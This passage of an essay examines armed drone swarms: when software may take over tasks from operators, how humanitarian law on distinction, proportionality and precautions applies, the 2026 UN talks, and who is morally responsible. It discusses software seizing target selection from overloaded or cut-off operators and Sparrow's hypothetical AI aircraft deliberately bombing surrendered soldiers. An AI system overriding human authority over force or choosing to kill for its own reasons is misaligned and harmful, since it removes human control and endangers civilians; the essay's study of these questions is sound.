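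Suppose the operator of the 24 drones hands over route planning in minute 12 and gets it back in minute 20. At 10 m/s, a drone covers 4.8 km in those eight minutes. Two drones have failed, and five have left their squares to cover the gaps. A map shows where the drones are now, but not which squares they have finished or why three of them are avoiding the north-east corner. If the operator sends those three back to their squares, they may fly into the power lines they had been avoiding.

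The 2022 paper cites research in which people took up to seven seconds to recover their awareness of a task after switching to it. Ten switches could therefore take up to 70 seconds, nearly the time needed to check two flagged vehicles at 40 seconds each. Catching up on target selection would probably take longer, because the operator would need to know which vehicles the software had dismissed as well as which it had flagged.

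Nam and colleagues found that participants' trust followed the swarm's actual performance slightly more closely when the algorithm was steering, which the researchers take as a sign of better situation awareness. This suggests that handing over control may sometimes help the operator, but the correlation was weak, and an operator needs to know much more than roughly how well a search is going in order to take over.

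Frequent switching makes these problems worse. If software takes over a task when workload passes 80 per cent and returns it as soon as workload drops below that level, the task may change hands every few seconds. Designers can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for the return, such as 60 per cent. They can also have the software announce each handover in advance, list what has changed, and keep the task until the operator accepts it.

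### Should authority over force ever change hands?

Flexible autonomy could reduce the operator's role in an armed swarm's attacks when the operator is busiest. In the time budget, flags arrive faster than the operator can check them, so a workload trigger would soon activate. If the software could then hand target selection and attack to the drones, swarm A, in which the operator chooses every target, would become swarm B, in which the drones choose them. This would happen when the most vehicles needed judging, perhaps because the drones had reached a busy road.

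If a swarm's software can change the level of human involvement during a mission, a commander should judge the swarm by the lowest level the software can select, not by the average. The operator might hold authority over force for 28 minutes out of 30, and the drones might make all of the mission's strikes in the other two.

Some triggers could also take control away from careful operators. In the flocking experiment, a low rate of finds counted as poor performance. If designers treated a low rate of strikes the same way, an operator who correctly rejected a row of tractors would appear to be failing, and the software could take over. A countdown like the one in that experiment would be an even weaker safeguard than the timed vetoes Sharkey rejects, because a single missed veto would let the drones make many strikes.

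Alternatively, control of navigation, spacing and task sharing could shift between the operator and the drones while the operator keeps authority over force. The evidence for flexible autonomy comes from tasks such as searching and steering, where mistakes do less harm, and none of the swarm experiments tested decisions to attack. Keeping authority over force fixed also lets the commander know before launch who will decide on each strike, and it makes testing easier. In the 24-drone example, engineers would have 2⁷ = 128 arrangements to test if all seven functions could shift, but 2³ = 8 if only navigation, spacing and task sharing could.

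The rule would let some targets escape. Automating navigation would not help an operator who is already only checking flags, so the software would have to slow the search, for example by holding back more than nine of the 24 drones until the queue cleared. The drones' routes affect the operator's view of each vehicle, so the rule should also protect the pictures and time the operator needs. The rule can still let the software make the swarm more cautious, for example by suspending attacks when the operator seems overloaded.

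The rule that only an operator may order an attack is hardest to defend when radio links fail, because the operator can no longer exercise that authority. An enemy could prevent the whole swarm from attacking by jamming its links. If the drones are protecting a ship from incoming missiles, the crew may die while the drones wait for an order that cannot arrive.

But if the drones may attack on their own whenever the link fails, a jammer, a hill or a broken aerial can end human control. An enemy who jammed the swarm over a town could set off unsupervised attacks among civilians. A commander could reduce this danger by deciding before launch what the drones may attack without a link, such as missiles approaching the ship within the next ten minutes. A person would then have made the decision, though without seeing the situation in which the drones act on it. That seems defensible over open sea,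 where an operator would notice little that the commander could not have foreseen. It is much harder to defend for attacks on vehicles near a village, where the operator is most useful for noticing the unexpected.

A fixed rule must also cover attacks already under way. For example, an operator might order a strike on a truck, but the link might then fail and a bus pull up beside the truck. A rule that covers only who may start an attack would let the drone continue, because a human ordered the strike. If authority over force includes the power to stop an attack, the drone should break off, because nobody can now call off the strike.

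## Applying the law of armed conflict to a swarm attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already includes a duty to call off an attack that has gone wrong. The main text on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its drafters had aircrews and gunners in mind and wrote nothing about autonomy. They placed the duties on people, chiefly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whatever the weapon.

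Russia, Ukraine and most other states are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts the core rules on attacks as customary law, which develops from states' consistent practice. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly affirmed in its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapon systems.

No treaty in force specifies how autonomous a weapon may be. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes binding standards specific to these weapons as "virtually non-existent". A score of 7 on Sheridan's scale or 5 on Sharkey's therefore does not by itself make a swarm unlawful. Using a swarm is unlawful if the people responsible cannot carry out their legal duties with it. This can be the case even when an operator approves every strike, if the operator has only blurred pictures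 to go on.

### Distinction: what the drones may strike

Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank qualifies by its nature and a bus may qualify by its use while it carries troops, but the ICRC warns that the bus may have returned to civilian service by the time a weapon strikes it.

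In the example of 24 drones searching for military vehicles, the operator of swarm A has to decide whether each vehicle is a lawful target, as a pilot would. In swarm B the software selects targets using a description the commander supplied before launch. The software recognises types of vehicle, but whether a vehicle is a lawful target depends partly on how people are using it. A military ambulance may be the same model as a supply truck, yet the law protects it while it is used only for medical work. If a truck's crew have climbed out and surrendered, the truck may still be a lawful target, but the crew standing beside it are not. Either the software has to recognise these exceptions, or the commander has to send the drones somewhere these cases are very unlikely to arise.

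In cases of doubt, the protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not serving the enemy. It sets no numerical threshold for doubt, so a confidence score of 95 per cent does not by itself make a drone's strike lawful or unlawful. The figure can also be misleading. Suppose the drones inspect 200 vehicles, of which 10 are military, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It will identify as military nine or ten of the military vehicles and about as many civilian ones. A commander who knew that only a few of the vehicles were military would have good reason to doubt each identification.

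The protocol also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. This ban poses the most serious legal problem for swarms with emergent behaviour. The law governs what an attack hits and whom it harms, and it does not require full predictability, since no artillery officer can predict exactly where each shell will land. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore overstates the requirement in arguing that AI-enabled weapons fail it because their choices cannot be fully predicted or explained in advance. A commander need not know which of 24 drones will strike a tank or what route it will take, but does need good grounds to expect that the drones will strike only tanks, only inside the chosen area, and with a charge of known size. Emergent coordination can therefore be lawful if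 only the drones' movements are unpredictable. If what they strike, or how many of them strike the same thing, is also unpredictable, the ban on indiscriminate attacks becomes hard to satisfy.

### Is one launch one attack or many?

The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, but it gives no method for counting them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that humanitarian law treats each attack as the result of a discrete decision, and argues that this assumption fails for swarms because they are decentralised by definition. However, many swarms have leaders, and even a leaderless swarm might strike only when a person orders it to. The objection does apply to swarm B, where one human decision may lead to up to 24 strikes.

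One could treat swarm B's 30-minute mission as a single attack or treat each strike as a separate attack. If the mission is a single attack, the commander would have to satisfy the law at launch for everything the drones go on to do. The same would be true if each strike is a separate attack, because only the commander decided on the strikes. Anyone supervising the swarm would have to call off strikes that turned out to be unlawful in either case, so neither way of counting attacks releases anyone from a duty.

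Whether a swarm's strikes count as one attack or several can change what commanders weigh when they judge proportionality. When they ratified Additional Protocol I, the United Kingdom and several other states declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, and not of isolated parts. For example, a swarm might be sent to strike twenty trucks, nineteen in open fields and one beside a clinic, where the strike would probably kill six civilians. Six deaths would very probably be excessive if the commander weighed them against the destruction of that one truck, but might not be if he or she weighed them against the destruction of all twenty.

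This kind of pooling makes sense when the strikes depend on one another, as when six drones must disable a radar before the others can reach the missile launchers it protects. Strikes on trucks scattered across a district do not depend on one another in this way. The duty to take precautions also limits what a commander can gain by pooling. Attackers must take all feasible steps to minimise civilian harm, so a commander who can leave out the twentieth truck without losing much military advantage must do so, even if the attack as a whole would be proportionate. The duty to verify targets covers all "the objectives to be attacked", so calling twenty strikes one attack does not reduce the number of vehicles that somebody has to check.

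A sensible reading is that several strikes form one attack only while a single judgement can cover them all. This is close to the test that the campaign group Article 36 proposed in 2013. If half of a column of tanks left the desert for a village, striking that half would be a new attack. States have not agreed to this reading, and the protocol does not contain it.

Article 51(5)(a) of the protocol classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as a single objective when they are in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. The rule was a response to the area bombing of the Second World War, in which bombers destroyed whole districts to hit the factories and railway yards inside them.

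A swarm that hits six launchers in a town with six small charges does not destroy the streets between them, so it probably does not break this rule. A commander who makes a single decision to attack "the launchers in the town" has arguably treated them as one objective, even though the explosions are separate. The rule's wording fits that reading less well, because it concerns the bombardment rather than the decision behind it. The objection still matters in practice, because one launcher may stand in a factory yard and another beside a block of flats, and precautions and proportionality require the commander to consider that difference.

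The rule against treating clearly separate military targets as a single target would prohibit saturating a neighbourhood with a swarm because several vehicles were somewhere inside it. A commander whose drones can each hit a single truck could not credibly claim, as one with old artillery might, that two targets 200 m apart were too close to attack separately.

### Judging proportionality before anyone has found the targets

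An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected from the available information, not how things turned out. The protocol requires this judgement when someone decides to launch an attack, and it requires people to cancel or suspend the attack if it later becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

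The operator of swarm A can see each vehicle on the screen while weighing the expected civilian harm of a strike against its military advantage. In swarm B, the commander has to make that judgement before anyone has found a vehicle. Both the harm and the advantage could vary greatly between vehicles, since one truck might carry a radio jammer and the next might be empty.

The law does not in principle forbid judging an attack in advance. It permits anti-tank mines, although the army that lays them does not know which vehicle will set them off. But states accepted these mines together with extra rules on recording, marking and clearing minefields, because nobody would be present to judge when a vehicle arrived. This precedent supports both the view that a commander can lawfully decide on an attack without having seen the target and the view that weapons that work this way need additional rules.

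A commander who judges proportionality in advance should not rely on average expected harm. If half the vehicles in the search area are in fields and half are beside houses, the average may look acceptable even though half of the strikes would be disproportionate. Unless the drones can reliably tell the two situations apart, the commander has to exclude the houses from the search area or require human approval before each strike. Small risks also add up across strikes. If each of twenty strikes has an independent 5 per cent chance of killing a bystander, the chance that at least one will do so is about 64 per cent, and the commander could not afterwards call that death unexpected.

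The judgement also goes out of date. A road that was empty at launch may fill with people leaving a market 25 minutes later. If swarm B's operator sees this, the duty to suspend the attack applies. If nobody is watching, the commander should have allowed for such a change or chosen a mission short enough to make it unlikely.

### Precautions when orders arrive late

Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the targets, and choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

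It is difficult for a leaderless swarm to choose the target that endangers civilians least. If the drones hold an auction and the nearest one strikes, the choice depends on distance, when by law it should depend on civilian safety. Designers could include danger to civilians in the bids, but the drones would then need a way to estimate it. Giving warnings is also difficult, because the commander of swarm B can warn a whole district but cannot warn the people near a particular truck before the drones have found it.

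Verbruggen argues that swarms generally make the duty of precaution harder to fulfil. Legal advisers normally check an attack before launch, and the operator of a drone or aircraft checks again for changes before the final strike. Slow communication links and simple sensors make this second check harder with a swarm. If the swarm plans how to complete the mission itself, nobody can guarantee that its plan will comply with the law.

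The usual reply is that commanders exercise much of their lawful control in planning. Verbruggen herself notes that, before launch, planners can restrict which modes a weapon may use, where it may go and for how long, and legal advisers can assess its use in that setting. Armed forces already rely on this for cruise missiles, whose crews choose the target hours before impact and may not see it again.

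The comparison works well for a fixed target, such as a radar station that analysts have studied for weeks. It works much less well when the drones have to find their targets, because the planners have studied an area and a type of vehicle but no specific target. Planning can then replace the second look only where almost nothing relevant could change, such as on an empty stretch of sea, so somebody still needs to look again in a farming district.

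The word "feasible" limits what the law requires. Several weapons treaties define feasible precautions as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. If a jammer cuts the link one second before impact, nobody breaks the law by failing to send an order that could not have arrived.

The circumstances also include the commander's earlier choices. In the time budget for the 24 drones, one operator could check only 45 of 72 flagged vehicles. The commander could not excuse the failure to check the other 27 by saying the operator ran out of time, because sending ten drones would have given the operator enough time. Similarly, sending a swarm without a dependable link is hard to defend if a swarm with one could have done the job.

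The duty to cancel an attack arises when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, is under special protection, or could be hit only with excessive civilian harm. If a drone's camera records children beside a truck but the drone doesn't send the picture to anyone, the danger has not become apparent to any person. On a narrow reading, the duty would then never arise, and a commander could escape it by using drones that send back no information. The duties to verify targets and to choose suitable weapons prevent this, because they apply before launch and include choosing, where feasible, a weapon that lets people see and react.

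A weapon is not unlawful just because nobody can recall it. Artillery shells cannot be recalled either, but they land within a minute or two, while the drones may search for half an hour. The comparison with artillery weakens the longer a weapon operates after the last human judgement.

A commander may sometimes have no better option. Suppose an enemy battery is shelling a town and jamming every radio link around it, and only a swarm that works without a link can reach the battery. The missing second look could then be excused because it wasn't feasible, but the attack would still be unlawful if the commander expected it to cause excessive harm. The ban on disproportionate attacks has no exception for cases where nothing better is feasible.

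### Explosives left on the ground

Verbruggen's other legal argument concerns the drones that never reach a target. The enemy will probably shoot some of them down, and a fallen drone with an unexploded charge could kill a farmer or a child weeks later. Wreckage can also make land unusable or leak toxic material.

She treats this as a breach of distinction. It fits better under precautions and proportionality, since nobody has directed the fallen drone at civilians. A commander who expects to lose six armed drones over farmland should count the danger from their explosive charges as part of the expected harm. The commander should also prefer drones that arm only on the final approach, if they are available. Shells and bombs also fail to explode, but swarms may make the danger worse because their designers make the units cheap, expecting to lose many of them.

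Protocol V to the CCW, on explosive remnants of war, requires the states bound by it to record, as far as practicable, where they used explosives, and to clear what remains in territory they control once active fighting ends. Drones that log their position could make this easier than it is with shells, if the log survives the crash.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions could affect how a swarm is launched. It bans weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each, except for some advanced designs that carry fewer than ten submunitions and meet several other conditions. The treaty might therefore prohibit its parties from using a missile that releases 24 small exploding drones, but it would not prohibit the same drones if they took off from the ground. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not joined the convention.

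### Reviewing a swarm before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the protocol requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, stresses that the parties are already legally obliged to conduct these reviews. The United States is not a party and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

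The duty is broad, but the protocol lets each state choose its method and does not require it to publish the results. Verbruggen reports that many states lack adequate procedures. She also found it unclear whether each country in a joint European project must carry out its own review. A guide for applicants to an EU defence research programme did not mention the reviews.

Reviewers must first decide whether to examine a single drone or the whole swarm. If they examine one drone and its explosive charge, they will miss anything that arises only when many drones interact. If they examine 24 drones together, their findings may not hold for 60, because group behaviour can change with numbers. Reviewers must also decide when a software update warrants a new review. Retraining the program that recognises vehicles does warrant one, even if the aircraft looks the same, because it changes what the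 swarm will attack. Repainting the aircraft doesn't warrant a new review, but for changes between these two cases, states have no agreed test for when a modified weapon becomes a new one.

A legal review can approve a swarm with conditions. Lawyers might approve it for use against warships on the open sea but prohibit it in towns, or approve it only up to the size that engineers have tested. These conditions help only if they reach the commander, who still has to decide whether a particular attack is lawful, even when the weapon has been approved.

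### Who is liable in law

Not every unlawful attack makes someone criminally liable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and doubts that prosecutors would charge a commander whose swarm killed people unforeseeably while nobody could observe it. That seems right if the deaths were unforeseeable, but it is less clear for a commander who knew from tests that the software often confused tractors with rocket launchers and used it near farms anyway. Lawyers disagree about whether such recklessness is enough for a war crime.

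The state's liability is simpler. Under the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it, whether or not a court convicts anyone. People can also bear moral responsibility without having broken any law.

### Four thresholds and what each would permit

States and organisations disagree about whether these general duties are enough. Their proposals are similar for swarms like A but differ greatly for swarms like B.

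Some governments consider existing law sufficient. JURIST reports that at the CCW review conference in November 2026, Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, while the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye has said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On this view, swarm B would be lawful wherever its commander could meet every duty in advance, which might be possible at sea but would be very difficult near a village.

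The US military sets its own standard in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exemptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks.

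For a swarm, the directive's definitions matter more than the word "appropriate". The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An order to strike a particular convoy would probably fit that description, so a swarm that divided up the convoy's vehicles by itself might not need the special review. An order to strike any military vehicle in a 6 km² rectangle specifies a class of targets, so swarm B would count as autonomous. The directive also restricts swarms in a way that is easier to test than "appropriate". Weapons must complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further instructions.

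States that want a treaty have not agreed on its contents. In October 2026, seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol during 2027. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) notes that their proposal contained no specific prohibitions and would have built on the elements the UN expert group had drafted.

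The July 2026 draft of those elements therefore gives the best idea of what a treaty might contain. According to the ICRC, it would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It would also require human judgement and control, along with testing in realistic and variable conditions. Among the draft's control measures, Human Rights Watch (2026) highlights that only a human should be able to change a weapon's targets and mission parameters, and that people should be able to deactivate the weapon.

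Under these measures, drones could still decide among themselves which of them strikes a tank, but if they found no tanks, they could not add trucks to the list of targets. Software that widened the search area or lowered the confidence needed for a strike would probably break the rule as well. A swarm designed to fight without any link would have trouble meeting the requirement for a way to deactivate the weapon, though a timer that ended the mission might partly meet it. Swarm B could comply if its commander restricted it to a suitable area.

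The ICRC considers the draft a good starting point but thinks it lacks essential limits. Its basic concern, explained in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that users probably will not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of violations. For example, they might attack wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

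The ICRC would restrict the objects that autonomous weapons may target to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The expert group's rolling text of December 2025 still contained this restriction, but the July draft did not. In its 2021 position, the ICRC also called for limits on the duration, area and scale of use, and suggested confining these weapons to situations where no civilians are present.

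| Threshold | Operator chooses each vehicle (swarm A) | Drones choose vehicles near a village (swarm B) | Drones choose people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law alone | Lawful if the operator can judge each strike | Lawful only if the commander can meet every duty in advance | No specific ban, but very hard to do lawfully |
| US directive, 2023 version | Permitted without the special review | Possible after senior review | Possible after senior review |
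| UN draft of July 2026 | Permitted | Possible if people can anticipate and limit the effects | No specific ban |
| ICRC | Permitted | Ruled out if civilians are present | Banned |

The restriction to objects that are military by nature suits what software can do. A camera can often recognise a tank from its shape, but nobody can tell from shape alone whether a white van is carrying mortar shells or bread. The military disadvantage is that fighters who travel in civilian pickups would be safe from drones that choose their own targets, and an enemy could exploit that. An operator could still order a strike on such a pickup, though, so the rule would require human judgement when a target's lawfulness depends on how it is being used.

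A swarm confined to attacking tanks could still cause excessive harm to people nearby if the enemy parked the tanks in a market square. The ICRC's limits on place and time therefore matter as much as its limits on targets.

### The UN talks in 2026

The expert group finished its work in September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the July draft, a revised draft of 3 September and a final report. In a UN transcript, the group's chair says members adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. The report contains elements for a possible instrument but does not settle whether the instrument would be binding.

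*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final report as heavily watered down. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the report a good start and says it covers human control before and during use. But he objects that it leaves a gap when jamming cuts a drone off, because only the decisions people made before launch can then count. For swarms built to keep fighting through jamming, that gap could cover most of the mission.

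Many states supported the group's work. Automated Decision Research counted more than seventy that accepted the elements as a basis for negotiations in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

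At the review conference in Geneva, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold describes how its supporters gave way during the last night. By about two in the morning, the proposal was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference adopted the weaker mandate on 21 November.

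The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, but Russia, the United States or any other party can still stop it from becoming a binding CCW protocol. Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty agreed outside the CCW could avoid the veto, but it would bind only the states that joined it, and those most likely to field large armed swarms might stay out. Commanders from states that stayed out would still have to meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution in every attack.

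## Deciding who is morally responsible for what a swarm does

An attack can be entirely lawful and still give people grounds for moral complaint. Suppose swarm B's drones, which choose and strike vehicles without human approval, find an army supply truck on an empty road and destroy it. The truck was a lawful target, no civilian was near, and the commander had good reason to expect strikes of this kind. Yet no person decided that this driver should die, and nobody could explain to the driver's family why the drones picked that truck.

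*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists three ethical objections to autonomous weapons. Machines may fail to make the distinctions that the laws of war require. It may be wrong in principle to let a machine control life and death, however advanced it is. A machine's involvement may also make it impossible to hold anyone responsible for a wrongful death. Better software could resolve the first objection, and the law already covers most of it. The other two can remain even when nobody has broken a rule.

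Using a swarm can be illegal even when it is clear who is responsible. For example, a commander who sends a swarm into a town knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers has broken the law and is clearly responsible for the resulting deaths.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a definition of meaningful human control that engineers could design for. They began with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to do it, so they are not responsible in the ordinary way for not helping. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process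 through which people act, and adapt both requirements to cover the people and the weapon together.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if the facts were different. For example, it would have to detect children standing beside the truck and hold fire, and also detect when no children were there.

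A good record does not prove that a system passes this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A swarm that recognised military trucks by their desert surroundings could likewise succeed in every desert trial and then fail among farms. A system can meet the condition without being perfect, but somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough. People can also disagree about which reasons count. The relevant reasons may include those of legislators or designers as well as the operator's.

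The second condition is tracing. At least one person who helped to design or use the system must understand what it can do, what effects it might have, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. The driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

Tracing can therefore succeed when nobody is supervising the strike. It can also fail in a well-meaning organisation, for example if the programmers know the software's limits but assume that moral decisions are the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software. No single person then has all the necessary understanding, even though the group does.

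### A led swarm and an emergent one

Swarm B could have a lead drone that collects reports and assigns strikes, or each drone could respond only to its neighbours. A drone north of a farm sees children run behind a parked truck, while a drone to the south sees only the truck.

The lead drone receives both reports, so engineers can program it to cancel the strike. In the emergent swarm, the southern drone may never receive the other drone's report of the children, in which case it attacks. The swarm's behaviour then does not track the children's presence, even though one drone detected them.

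An emergent swarm can track some reasons well, though. A rule that each drone holds fire whenever it detects a person within 50 m of a target needs no coordination and still works if any drone is lost. Reasons that concern the swarm's combined effect are harder to track. A commander might accept one small explosion beside a barn but not four, or want the attack to stop once a wrecked truck has blocked the road. A drone that senses only its neighbours may be unable to count the strikes. Engineers therefore need separate tests for the reasons that apply to each strike and those that apply to the attack as a whole.

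Tracing is also easier with a lead drone, because an engineer can explain the rule by which it assigns strikes and a commander can learn it. In an emergent swarm, as Couzin's model shows, someone can know the whole program and still not know what the group will do. But tracing only requires someone to understand the swarm's capabilities and possible effects, not to predict every drone's path. A commander who had studied hundreds of test runs might therefore meet the condition, though only for swarms of the size tested and in similar terrain.

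### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible in *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with Article 36's later paper. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when a machine does it.

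The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong people. If the weapon learns from experience, they could neither predict nor control its later choices, much as parents do not control their grown children. The commander sent the weapon but did not choose the target. We cannot hold the weapon itself responsible unless we can punish it, and for that it would have to be able to suffer.

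Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that killing enemies when no one can answer for their deaths treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. An army could declare the commander responsible, but it would then risk punishing an officer for something outside their control.

This argument applies less directly to swarms than it may seem. Sparrow is writing about machines that choose for reasons of their own, and he says that unpredictability alone does not show that a machine does this. He compares existing autonomous weapons to artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Drones in an emergent swarm may be unpredictable even though each follows a few simple rules. Sparrow's remarks about anti-personnel mines fit swarm B better. When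 an army lays mines, nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. The commander of swarm B has likewise described a type of vehicle and left it to chance which drivers come along.

### Commanders and designers

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to fully control but are too young to blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue that someone can still be responsible. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from Uganda, abducted and armed children. Nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving weapons to someone unfit to use them is at least negligent, and so is launching a swarm that one does not understand.

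That reply is convincing when a commander has been careless. It is less clear who, if anyone, is responsible when everyone has taken care and the swarm still kills the wrong person. Simpson and Müller address this case with an idea from engineering, the tolerance level, which is how reliable a system has to be. An engineer must build a bridge to the required standard, an official must inspect it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If they all do so and the bridge is destroyed by rain expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame.

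For weapons, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the approved conditions of use. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would then be to blame for some wrongful killings. If the authorities tolerated one wrong strike in 100, about 5% of five-strike missions could hit a wrong target with nobody at fault. An average may also hide a danger specific to swarms, because if drones copy their neighbours, one mistaken identification could lead six of them to attack the same family.

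Sparrow also allows for accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. The disagreement is about whether setting an acceptable error rate counts as taking responsibility for the people those errors kill. A regulator who publishes the rate, signs for it and has to defend it to the victims' families seems to have taken some responsibility. If the rate is only a number in a procurement contract, with nobody's name attached, the case is much closer to that of the mines.

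Designers often understand a swarm's interactions better than anyone, which makes them natural people to hold responsible, but few mechanisms exist to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* contrasts weapons with self-driving cars. Car companies such as Volvo intend to accept responsibility for accidents involving their self-driving cars whether or not the company was at fault, which gives them a strong incentive to build safe cars. "You don't really have liability in war," says Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, though an army could sue its supplier over a bad product. Human Rights Watch (2015) also judged existing legal mechanisms inadequate for the harm that fully autonomous weapons might do.

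### Responsibility in the wider organisation

Looking for one responsible person may misrepresent how armed forces work. Merel Ekelhof, a co-author of the UN study of swarms, argues this in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog. In her example, an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have approved the target, and specialists have estimated the risk to civilians. The pilot flies within range of the compound, a computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot will probably never see the target and makes no legal assessment of it.

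This routine mission might lack meaningful human control if the term meant the operator's control over the weapon. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread across the people who set objectives, approve targets and impose restrictions, and that we should ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. Her later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, develops the same argument. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Army's academy, makes a similar point with an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants. It argues that the public debate about the operator's control should also consider the designers and the planner who authorised the weapon's use there.

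The philosopher Steven Umbrello combines Ekelhof's account with tracking and tracing in two tiers. On the operational tier, planners choose the mission, the area and the civilian harm they will accept. On the design tier, engineers build a weapon that responds to the planners' reasons and that people can understand. Both tiers are needed, because a weapon that doesn't respond to the plan can do great harm inside the permitted area, and one that does will still do harm if the plan is bad. If a weapon kills more civilians than the planners accepted, investigators can ask whether its designers made it responsive enough. If it was not, nobody should have deployed it. Umbrello argues that with both tiers in place, even full autonomy in selecting targets is not a problem in itself.

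But the planners of the F-16 mission knew which compound the pilot would bomb, while the planners of swarm B cannot judge a truck that nobody has found yet or foresee how the drones will react to one another. Ekelhof says that control is also distributed when pilots receive targets in flight, sometimes with very little information. In those missions, however, somebody else has chosen the target and can answer for the choice, whereas in swarm B nobody has chosen it.

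Umbrello concedes that planning may not be enough for weapons that face changing situations, and relies on good design to compensate. He expects this problem mainly with ground robots and is less concerned about aircraft. Drones that hunt for vehicles among farms seem closer to ground robots, because the problem depends on how quickly the situation around the target changes.

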